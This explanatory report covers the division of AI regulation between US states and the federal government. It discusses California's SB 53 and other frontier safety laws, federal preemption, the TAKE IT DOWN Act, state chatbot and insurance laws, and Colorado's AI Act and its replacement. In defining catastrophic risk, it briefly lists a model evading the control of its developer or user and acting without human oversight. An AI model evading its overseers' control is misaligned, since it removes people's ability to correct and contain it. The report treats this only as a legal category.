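# State and Federal Roles in Regulating AI in the United States: Narrow State Laws, Catastrophic Risk and the Limits of State Power

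## What is being divided between the states and Washington?

The states and the federal government can both make law about artificial intelligence (AI), which the Constitution assigns to neither. State legislatures have so far passed many AI laws, most of them limited to a single use of the technology, such as companion chatbots (programs that act as a friend or partner), deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) or insurers' decisions. In Washington, the debate has moved to catastrophic risk, the possibility that one of the most capable models contributes to mass casualties or very large damage through a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

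That pattern, based on the number of laws, is misleading on its own because a few states have also legislated on catastrophic risk. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by the startup advocacy group Engine, lists California, New York and Illinois. Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026, so the broad statutory safety duties on the leading AI companies come from states. Congress has, however, passed a narrow law of the kind more common in the states. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) deals with intimate images, real or fake, published without the consent of the person shown.

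### Laws on use and laws on development

A use-specific law governs AI in one setting or product. Colorado's HB 1139, passed in 2026, is an example (HB and SB stand for House Bill and Senate Bill). According to Engine, it prohibits health insurers from denying coverage solely because of AI-generated data about a group, and it requires a qualified person to make the final decision whenever AI recommends a denial. The duty falls on the insurer and applies when the insurer uses AI on someone's coverage. Other use-specific laws are even narrower. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* lists a North Dakota law against stalking people with an AI-powered robot and an Oregon law that bars AI agents from using titles such as "registered nurse".

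California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, regulates the development of AI models. AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it must write, follow and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This duty depends on computing power and revenue, not on how customers use the model. The framework must also cover the developer's own internal use, so a company can have obligations under SB 53 before it has sold anything.

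Some rules about development have nothing to do with catastrophe. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish general information about their training data. Connecticut's SB 5, which Engine also covers, puts rules for frontier developers and rules for chatbots in the same act, so the distinction between use and development works better for sorting individual duties than whole statutes.

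### What "catastrophic risk" means

The phrase has a technical meaning in these laws, and each law sets its own threshold. In SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident. It also has to come about in one of the ways on a short list:

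- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The list covers both misuse by people and malfunction of the model itself. The legislature excluded risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

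The definition excludes many harms that people reasonably fear from AI. If a chatbot drew a hundred teenagers towards self-harm, one after another, the definition would not cover it, because the harm would not be a single incident or fit the list. Nor would the definition cover thousands of wrongful insurance denials. State legislators have mostly dealt with harms like these through laws on specific uses of AI. A frontier safety law targets rarer and larger events, and its duties apply whether or not such an event has ever happened.

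### Where each level gets its authority

State authority is more general than federal authority. In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 case about the federal health insurance law, the Supreme Court explained that state governments don't need the Constitution's permission to act, because it is not the source of their power. The passage, which Miller Politics reproduces, gives punishing street crime, running public schools and zoning land as examples. Lawyers call this general power to govern the police power, and it covers laws for the health, safety and welfare of residents. Courts therefore presume that a state law is valid unless it conflicts with the Constitution, individual rights or valid federal law, as Open Casebook's *State Powers and Limits* notes.

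The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, most of them in Article I, Section 8. They include regulating commerce with foreign nations and among the states, taxing to provide for the common defence, declaring war and raising armies (National Archives transcript). The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the United States nor denies to the states (GPO, *Tenth Amendment*, 2012). No single clause covers foreign affairs. Federal authority there comes from the powers over foreign commerce and war, the treaty power that the President shares with the Senate, and Article I, Section 10, which forbids states to make treaties.

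Congress's power to regulate commerce is broad but limited. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on possessing a gun at or near a school. The ban's defenders argued that guns in school zones hurt the national economy. The Court answered that this reasoning would give Congress "a general police power of the sort retained by the States" (quoted in Justia's *Federal Police Power*).

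A federal law on frontier developers would fall well within that limit, since these companies sell the same models in every state and abroad. A state that tries to protect its residents from a biological attack is also using a familiar power, because preventing mass death is plainly a matter of health and safety. Both levels of government can therefore claim authority over the same companies and the same danger. Most of the legal dispute is about what happens to a state's law once Congress regulates, or tries to block state laws without setting rules of its own.

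### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has already used the commerce power on one AI problem, through the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 146*, the House passed the Act by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent. The President signed it on May 19, 2025.

The act has a criminal part and a part for online platforms. The criminal part makes it an offence, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. Congress tied the offence to its enumerated power with the phrase "in interstate or foreign commerce". The offence covers both authentic images and "digital forgeries", which are images made or altered with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum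 sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

Platforms that host users' content had until May 19, 2026, to set up a way for people to request the removal of intimate images. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a consumer alert from September, directs people to a site where they can report platforms that miss the deadline.

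States passed laws on intimate images before Congress did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), states had spent the previous 12 years passing such laws, and Congress gave victims a federal right to sue only in 2022. The same analysis notes that the criminal part of the act treats "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" as separate offences, while the removal part mentions only the former, so a platform could argue that it has no duty to remove deepfakes. The counter-argument looks stronger, because the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, but a court may still have to decide the question.

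### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. The resulting displacement of state law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, divides preemption into express and implied.

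Preemption is express when Congress states in a statute that it is displacing state law. It is implied when the statute has no such wording for the case at hand, but courts infer from its structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. Courts infer field preemption when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states, as the Supreme Court has found in nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals. They infer impossibility preemption when a company may be unable to obey both laws at once, and obstacle preemption when the state law may stand in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. Obstacle preemption is the least predictable kind because so much depends on how a judge describes Congress's aim.

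Congress can also write a savings clause, which protects some state law from displacement. The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has a similar provision, under which nothing in that part limits "any other relevant law". The phrase is broad enough to include state criminal law, although Congress's only example is a federal statute.

Even a clearly drafted preemption clause may not settle which state laws survive. As Adkins and colleagues point out, the Supreme Court held in 2000 that federal car safety rules impliedly displaced some state lawsuits that the statute's own preemption clause did not reach. The Court has also often presumed that federal law does not displace the states' police powers unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". It has applied this presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision the lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies where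 a statute has an express preemption clause. This inconsistency makes it harder to predict how a court would read a future federal AI law.

#### Floors and ceilings

Congress can set a standard as a federal floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or as a federal ceiling, which they may not exceed.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state. Congress could pass a law that allowed 30 days. If the federal rule were a floor, California's shorter deadline would still apply, and a developer that reported on day 15 would satisfy both governments. If it were a ceiling, California's deadline would be preempted. If Congress did not address state law at all, the developer could hardly claim that obeying both rules was impossible. It would have to argue that Congress chose 30 days as a deliberate balance and that California's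 deadline upset it. Because a court might or might not agree, people who care about the outcome fight hard over the wording of preemption provisions.

A moratorium is a federal ban on state AI laws for a set period. It is harsher than an ordinary ceiling because it need not come with any federal standard. The House put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill in 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the provision less like a floor than a ceiling, "a heavy one at that", and classes it as field preemption. That label is debatable, because the provision explicitly barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI, which makes it express preemption under the definitions in the congressional primer. Hung's underlying worry, that Congress would have displaced state rules without replacing them, applies under either label.

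### How a state bill becomes law

A state bill normally needs a majority in both chambers of the legislature (Nebraska has only one) and then the governor's signature. Finding time to pass it is often the hard part. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) lists New Mexico's session as running from January 20 to February 19 and Wyoming's as lasting less than four weeks. It shows only seven states meeting throughout the year. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas had no regular session in 2026 because their legislatures convene only in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Why 46 States Meet Annually* (2025).

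Many state legislators have other jobs. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) classifies 10 legislatures as full-time, 14 as part-time and 26 as in between. According to figures from 2014 and 2015, full-time legislatures had an average of 1,250 staff and paid members about $82,000 a year, while part-time ones had an average of 160 staff and paid about $18,000. California, New York and Illinois are in the full-time group.

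A governor can veto a bill, and legislatures usually need more than a simple majority to override the veto. Vetoes have shaped AI law a good deal. SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a bill with larger penalties and a duty to prevent others from misusing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* recounts. Virginia's governor vetoed a broad bill on high-risk AI the following year. In California, supporters of a vetoed bill can take the proposal to the voters. The backers of a bill on children and chatbots turned to a ballot initiative after Newsom vetoed it in 2025.

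The state attorney general usually enforces a state's AI laws. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Some laws also let individuals sue. Oregon's 2026 chatbot law does, and Engine believes this invites bad-faith claims against small companies. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad AI Act with a notice-and-disclosure law that only the attorney general can enforce. Under such a law, a resident who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain, but whether a case follows depends on the attorney general's staff and priorities.

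## What have state legislatures passed?

Twenty-nine states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Brennen directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), which counts state technology laws every year. States had enacted 121 AI laws by the same date in 2025 and finished that year with 159, nearly half of the 345 technology laws of all kinds that Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues counted in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025).

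The number of states passing AI laws fell from 39 in the first half of 2025 to 29 in the same period of 2026, a sharper drop than in the number of laws. Brennen suspects that federal pressure discouraged some legislatures. But part of the drop is due to the legislative calendar, because the four states with no regular session in 2026 had all passed AI laws in 2025. Another ten states without a new law were still in session on July 1.

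California followed in September, when Governor Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills that, among other things, limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). More AI laws came at the end of the month, announced together with new protections for workers in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

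The figure of 109 is therefore partial. NYU normally publishes its full-year count in December. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, released its own review of the year on December 1. According to the association's announcement of the review, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), nearly every state with a 2026 session introduced AI legislation. The announcement does not give a total number of laws.

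### Why the totals differ

Much bigger numbers also circulate, usually because they count bills rather than laws. Engine counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states in 2026. Most bills fail. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 1,208 bills and 145 laws for 2025, so about 12% of bills became law. For 2024 it lists 635 bills and 99 laws, or about 16%.

The other big difference is what counts as an AI bill. MultiState, which tracks legislation for paying clients, includes task forces, budget items for AI education, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. Under a definition that broad, Virginia's HB 797 counts as an AI law, even though it doesn't require companies to do anything. According to Engine, it directs a state commission to study whether independent organisations could check AI systems against best-practice standards.

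Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), used a much narrower definition in *The State of State AI*. They looked for bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI. They excluded bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and whole fields such as elections, housing and public education. That left 210 bills in 42 states in 2025.

Even counts of bills that affect companies depend on judgement about which bills to include. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) found 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. The 2025 count is almost three times FPF's for that year. NCSL's full tracker, which isn't limited to the private sector, already had more than 800 bills by March 20, 2026, according to the Free State Foundation's *State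 Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says in its *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) that its regular updates leave out insurance, deepfakes and government use of AI. Those exclusions may suit clients who build software, but anyone who took the updates for a full list would miss several of the subjects on which states have legislated most.

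Trackers also differ on when to count a bill as a law. FPF lists 20 of its 210 bills, about 9%, as "enrolled or enacted". An enrolled bill has passed the legislature but may still be awaiting the governor's decision. When the report came out in October 2025, governors had signed only 11 of the 20, or about 5% of the 210. FPF's online summary, *The State of State AI* (2025), lists one of the other nine, California's SB 11, as enrolled, but Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it.

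A count can also be out of date. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100 laws in 38 states for 2025. That is closer to NYU's mid-year count than to its final one, so the figure may date from the summer.

| Source | Period | What it includes | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | January to June 2026 | AI laws (data centre laws counted separately) | More than 100 on chatbots; no overall figure | 109 |
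| Brennen and colleagues | 2025 | AI laws (data centre laws counted separately) | No figure | 159 |
| MultiState | 2025 | Anything AI-related, including task forces and budget items | 1,208 | 145 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | 2025 | AI-related bills | More than 1,000 | About 100 |
| Gluck and colleagues | January to October 2025 | Bills that could affect companies | 210 | 20, including 9 unsigned |
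| Engine | 2026 sessions | AI-related bills | More than 1,500 | No figure |

For 2025, the largest bill count in the table is almost six times the smallest. NYU's and MultiState's totals for laws are within about 10% of each other, so the number of laws is a better measure of what states have done than the number of bills. It is still a crude measure, because a law that creates a study commission counts the same as a major statute.

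### What the laws cover

Companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI legislation in 2026. Brennen counted more than 100 bills and 14 new laws by July. In 2025, only California and New York had passed companion chatbot laws. The number depends on the definition here too. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed 11 states with chatbot laws as of June, including California and New York. Legislators kept introducing bills through the year, and a later edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists 126 bills in 37 states.

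Most of the new laws build on the two from 2025. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that their chatbot is not human and to have a protocol for users in a mental health crisis. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), operators must also give minors extra protection, for example by blocking sexual content and enforcing regular breaks.

States have copied one another's ideas for chatbot laws, but the details vary. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) compares how often a chatbot has to remind people that it is a machine. Georgia requires a reminder every three hours for everyone and every hour for minors. Idaho and Nebraska require recurring reminders only for minors, every three hours, although operators must tell all users that the chatbot isn't human. A company could comply with all three by using Georgia's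 schedule everywhere. Age checks are harder to standardise, because they change who can use the product and what information a company has to collect. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

States also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, according to Brennen, including one in Republican-led Iowa and one in Democratic-led Washington. The rules mostly concern prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) describes requirements for human review of AI-assisted decisions, much like those in Colorado's HB 1139, and for records good enough to support an appeal.

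Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, calls health care the most active area of the year, while Engine says it was chatbots. The firm sorts laws into three groups: rules for consumers across all industries, health care, and employment. It has no separate group for chatbots, so it could hardly have ranked them first. Brennen's figures favour Engine's view if chatbots are compared with insurance alone.

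Engine reports that Colorado restricted AI in therapy in 2026 and Maine banned therapy chatbots. Washington passed a law on sexually explicit deepfakes and another that gives people a property right in their forged digital likeness. California's AB 621 makes a company liable for damages if it keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving notice, even if the company never made any of the images.

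Pricing is a newer subject. In 2026, Connecticut and Nebraska limited or regulated AI-enabled dynamic pricing, in which software changes prices as conditions change. FPF's summary also lists a 2025 New York law that requires businesses to disclose "personalized algorithmic pricing", which is based on information about the individual customer.

Connecticut now requires disclosures about layoffs in which AI played a part, according to Epstein Becker Green. Illinois regulated AI in job interviews as early as 2019.

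Many proposals concern the state's own use of AI. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that public-sector governance was the most common theme that year, with 223 bills. Such laws can still affect companies, because a state agency may buy its software only from vendors that meet the new standards.

No single subject dominates the 109 laws in NYU's mid-year count. Chatbots and health insurers together account for about 20, and the rest cover many kinds of products and decisions. This fits the description of state AI law as narrow.

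There are exceptions besides the frontier safety laws. Epstein Becker Green reports that "omnibus" laws, which apply across industries, continued to expand in 2026. This is compatible with Brennen's account of the near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by automated systems), because a law can cover every industry and require little more than a notice. Colorado's replacement for its AI Act is broad in that sense. Laws that cover many industries and also make companies assess and manage the risks of their systems have become rare.

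### Two laws on AI and therapy

Democratic-controlled Illinois and Republican-controlled Utah both passed laws on AI and mental health in 2025. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists both, along with Nevada, as states that prohibit AI from providing therapy independently. That description fits the Illinois law, but Utah's, as Gluck and colleagues describe it, looks more like a set of conditions for selling a mental health chatbot.

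Illinois's HB 1806 regulates AI therapy through professional licensing. Licensed therapists may use AI only for "supplementary support", and in some cases they need the client's consent. Nobody may offer AI therapy without a licensed professional. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which licenses therapists, enforces the law. Gluck and colleagues think that developers of general-purpose models may need safeguards to stop their products from acting as therapists, so the law could affect companies that never intended to offer therapy.

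Utah's HB 452 applies to the supplier of the chatbot. Before a conversation starts, the supplier must tell the user clearly that they are dealing with AI. The law also restricts sharing chat logs for advertising and showing advertisements during conversations, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker. The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law. A governance policy for the chatbot is voluntary, but a supplier that maintains one gains an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true.

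Legislators in Illinois and Utah saw the same problem with therapy chatbots, but Utah's were much more willing to allow the product. A start-up selling a therapy chatbot with no human therapist involved would break the law in Illinois, however well the chatbot performed. In Utah, the start-up could stay in business if it made the required disclosure and followed the rules on data and advertising.

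### How many are frontier safety laws?

Illinois is the only state known to have passed a new frontier safety law in 2026. Brennen's count ended before the bill became law, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it as enacted by October. Adding it to the mid-year total makes it one of 110 laws, or 0.9%. In 2025, California's and New York's frontier safety laws were two of 159, or 1.3%.

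Connecticut's SB 5 is a borderline case. Brennen found that its rules for frontier developers take only one provision from the California and New York laws, the protection for employees who report wrongdoing. It doesn't require developers to assess catastrophic risk or report incidents. Including it would raise the 2026 share to 1.8%.

The share depends much more on which laws are counted in the total. FPF's list of 20 enrolled or enacted bills in 2025 includes the California and New York laws, so frontier safety laws make up 10% of that list. That share is higher because FPF leaves out most laws that put no duties on companies. But its categories don't separate laws on AI use from laws on AI development, because it puts chatbots and frontier models under the same heading, "technology-specific".

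Neither percentage is a good measure of how many companies or models the laws reach, because one state's law can reach nearly all of the industry it is aimed at. Only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, and they generally sell the same models across the country. If California makes one of them write a safety framework for a model, the framework also covers the model that people use in Wyoming.

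Use-specific laws, by contrast, usually have effect only in the state that passes them. Iowa's restrictions on health insurers don't protect a patient whose insurer operates under another state's laws. Protecting patients nationwide would take close to 50 state laws, or one from Congress. Chatbot laws are somewhere in between, since a company may find it cheaper to give every user the protections that one state requires.

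This also means that a tenth frontier safety law would add little unless it required something new. Illinois added a new requirement, a yearly audit by an outside party. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the Illinois one. Engine reports that the company described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

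### Which party passes which laws?

States led by either party pass AI laws aimed at specific uses. By July 1, 2026, about 69% of the states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 61% of the states where Republicans held all three. Brennen counted six Democratic-led and eight Republican-led states with laws on companion chatbots and similar products. Both groups of states have also passed AI laws on mental health, professional licensing and intimate images.

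The divide between Republican and Democratic states on technology narrowed on several AI subjects, although Brennen and colleagues had expected it to deepen in their report on 2025. But the parties have mostly reached similar positions separately. Only 31% of the AI laws enacted in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, almost the same as the 32% in 2025.

Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats introduced more than 75% of the AI bills in 2025, while Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those signed into law. The Republican share of enacted measures was closer to 75% earlier in the year, but it fell when California's governor signed a large batch of bills. Any count that stops in summer will therefore tend to overstate Republican states' share of the year's AI laws.

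Only California, New York and Illinois, all controlled by Democrats, have passed frontier safety laws so far. Three laws are too few to show that Republican states won't pass one, and most Democratic states haven't passed one either.

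## Why do most state AI laws stay narrow?

Colorado is the best place to test explanations for why state AI laws stay narrow, because its legislature passed several narrow laws and one broad one, which never took effect. The legislature considered 38 bills mainly about AI from 2021 to early 2026, and 13 became law, according to *State Spotlight* (2026), a review by CAID, a University of Denver group that tracks state AI bills. The bills that became law tended to address well-defined harms to identifiable victims, build on existing kinds of law, have sponsors from both parties and draw little opposition from industry.

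### Familiar powers and identifiable victims

States already regulate insurers, license professionals and enforce laws on employment and consumer fraud. A state can fairly easily add a rule about AI in one of these fields because it already has an agency, penalties and legal definitions. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of consumer data and predictive models gave new duties to a commissioner who already supervised those companies. Most states have no such office for frontier models, so legislators would have to create one or give the job to officials with little experience of it.

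Identifiable victims also help a bill pass. Colorado has laws against AI-generated intimate images and against deepfakes used for harassment, and CAID credits their success partly to harms that are easy to describe. Someone whose face appeared in a fake pornographic video can testify at a committee hearing, but a possible future catastrophe has no victims yet who could do the same.

But a bill can fail even when its subject is narrow and its victims are easy to identify. A ban on landlords using software to coordinate rents meets both conditions, yet Colorado's legislature rejected one in 2024 and Governor Jared Polis vetoed another in 2025. CAID attributes the failure of the state's pricing bills to opposition from the real estate and software industries. Colorado's broad AI Act of 2024 also protected identifiable victims, such as rejected job applicants, and used existing consumer protection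 law, so something else must explain why it didn't last.

### The 2024 AI Act

The Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans or medical care. Developers and "deployers" (the businesses and other organisations that use such systems) had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

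A company that took certain steps would be presumed to have used reasonable care. Developers had to document their systems, publish a statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination and report newly discovered risks to the attorney general within 90 days. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. An employer that used software to rank job applicants would therefore have had to check the software for bias, and also let rejected applicants appeal to a human where feasible.

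The bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told colleagues that it had "started with a much broader scope", according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Rodriguez resisted calls, including from the governor's administration, to set up a task force instead. The House passed the bill 41 to 22, and the Senate gave final approval 28 to 7.

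Governor Polis, who belonged to the same party as the bill's sponsors, signed it in May 2024 "with reservations". In his signing letter, he warned of a "complex compliance regime". The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* quotes another passage, in which he wrote that protecting consumers from AI discrimination was "better considered and applied by the federal government".

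### The delay

The Act was due to take effect in February 2026. A bill to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, and Polis put the subject on the agenda of a special session that August, called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's new bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis cited in *Colorado’s AI Act* (Simon, 2025).

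The negotiations collapsed over liability. Rodriguez's bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for violations, so that either could have to pay the full damages. Simon reports that Rodriguez removed exceptions that would have protected some companies, and that opponents found the result unacceptable. Rodriguez then withdrew the liability provision, but by that time the deal had fallen apart. The legislature moved the Act's start date to June 30, 2026, and changed nothing else. (CAID describes the August statute as a new transparency law, but it is wrong on this point.)

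Legislators who opposed the delay blamed technology companies. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original Act, told colleagues, "They don't want to be responsible" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Other Democrats complained that the legislature was letting the industry bully it. These accounts come from the losing side and leave out some of the opposition. According to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, public bodies also objected to the liability clause, presumably because they use such systems themselves.

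Simon, who openly sympathised with the Act, saw the short delay as proof that it was resilient, because so many lobbyists had failed to weaken any of its duties. But the legislature replaced the Act less than nine months later.

### The federal lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) counts six constitutional claims, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) groups them under four headings:

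- **Free speech.** The company argued that the Act compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech.
- **Interstate commerce.** It argued that Colorado was regulating companies outside the state and burdening trade between states.
- **Vagueness.** It argued that key provisions were too unclear to satisfy due process.
- **Equal protection.** It objected that the Act prohibited algorithmic discrimination but exempted discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

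The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its complaint, which the Clearinghouse quotes, the department argued on equal protection grounds that a company can't monitor its system for unequal results without paying attention to race, sex and other protected characteristics. Because some disparities are inevitable, the department said, fear of liability would push companies to adjust their systems by demographic group, and the state would in effect be forcing them to discriminate.

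Colorado could reply that the Act required reasonable care rather than equal results, and that a company could earn the presumption of reasonable care through assessments, records and notices. The exemption for diversity was harder to defend against the charge that the Act treated some discrimination as acceptable. The court has not ruled on any of these claims.

Three days after the intervention, a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that the parties had jointly requested. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), the attorney general may not even open an investigation into violations that occur before the 14th day after the court rules on xAI's expected request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the lawsuit. The company doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules,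 and the docket showed no request by mid-November. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, so it protects companies from enforcement of the law that Colorado passed in May.

xAI has also challenged a much narrower law, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people. A federal court refused to block that law on July 31 and again on September 4, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). It's tempting to conclude that narrow laws are safer in court. But Minnesota fought xAI's requests, while Colorado agreed to a pause and was already preparing to rewrite its law, so the two results say little about how much a law's breadth matters.

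### The replacement

Work on the replacement began before the lawsuit. In October 2025, Polis convened a working group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and investors. On March 17, 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued, the group released a draft with unanimous support. The lawsuit may have added urgency, but it can't have prompted the draft. The law's approaching start date of June 30 was another reason to act.

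Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

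The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part AI played. That person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that ranks applicants with AI must therefore explain its use of the software, but the new law doesn't require the employer to check the software for bias. Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law still applies to the hiring decision.

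The new law also settles the argument over liability that ended the 2025 negotiations. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. A developer isn't liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer hadn't intended or marketed. A contract generally can't shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other.

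The law remains broad in some respects, although Colorado gave up the most demanding duties. It still covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services, with exemptions for some organisations that other laws already regulate. Unlike the 2024 Act, it has no exemption for small businesses that deploy AI (Alston & Bird, 2026).

The new law also had broad support. At a Senate committee hearing in May, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, the Colorado Technology Association and the state's hospital association all spoke in favour, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). Consumer Reports, a union local and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. The record lists no witness who opposed the bill outright. Some consumer advocates may have preferred a modest law with a firm date to a stronger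 one that legislators kept postponing. At the signing, Rodriguez called the 2024 Act "pretty aggressive" and admitted he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Business groups then turned to the rules for implementing the law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that obligations begin at least 12 months after Colorado publishes its final rules. The attorney general's office had offered to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations," but the Chamber objected that this promise wasn't binding.

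### Does Colorado's experience apply to catastrophic risk?

Colorado's history partly supports the claim that lobbying keeps state laws narrow. Companies helped defeat a deal they disliked, and the final law omits the duties they had fought. But Polis doubted the Act from the day he signed it, and public bodies also opposed stricter liability. Colorado might still have weakened the Act without the lobbyists, though perhaps more slowly or in a different form.

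The Act also drew unusually wide opposition. It covered so many kinds of decision that hospitals, schools, lenders and ordinary employers all had reasons to worry about compliance. A frontier safety law covers grave dangers but puts duties on only a handful of developers, so a hospital in Denver has little reason to lobby against it. Those developers can still be formidable opponents, and California's governor vetoed a stronger frontier bill in 2024 before signing SB 53. But some developers may accept a law they consider workable, as OpenAI did in Illinois.

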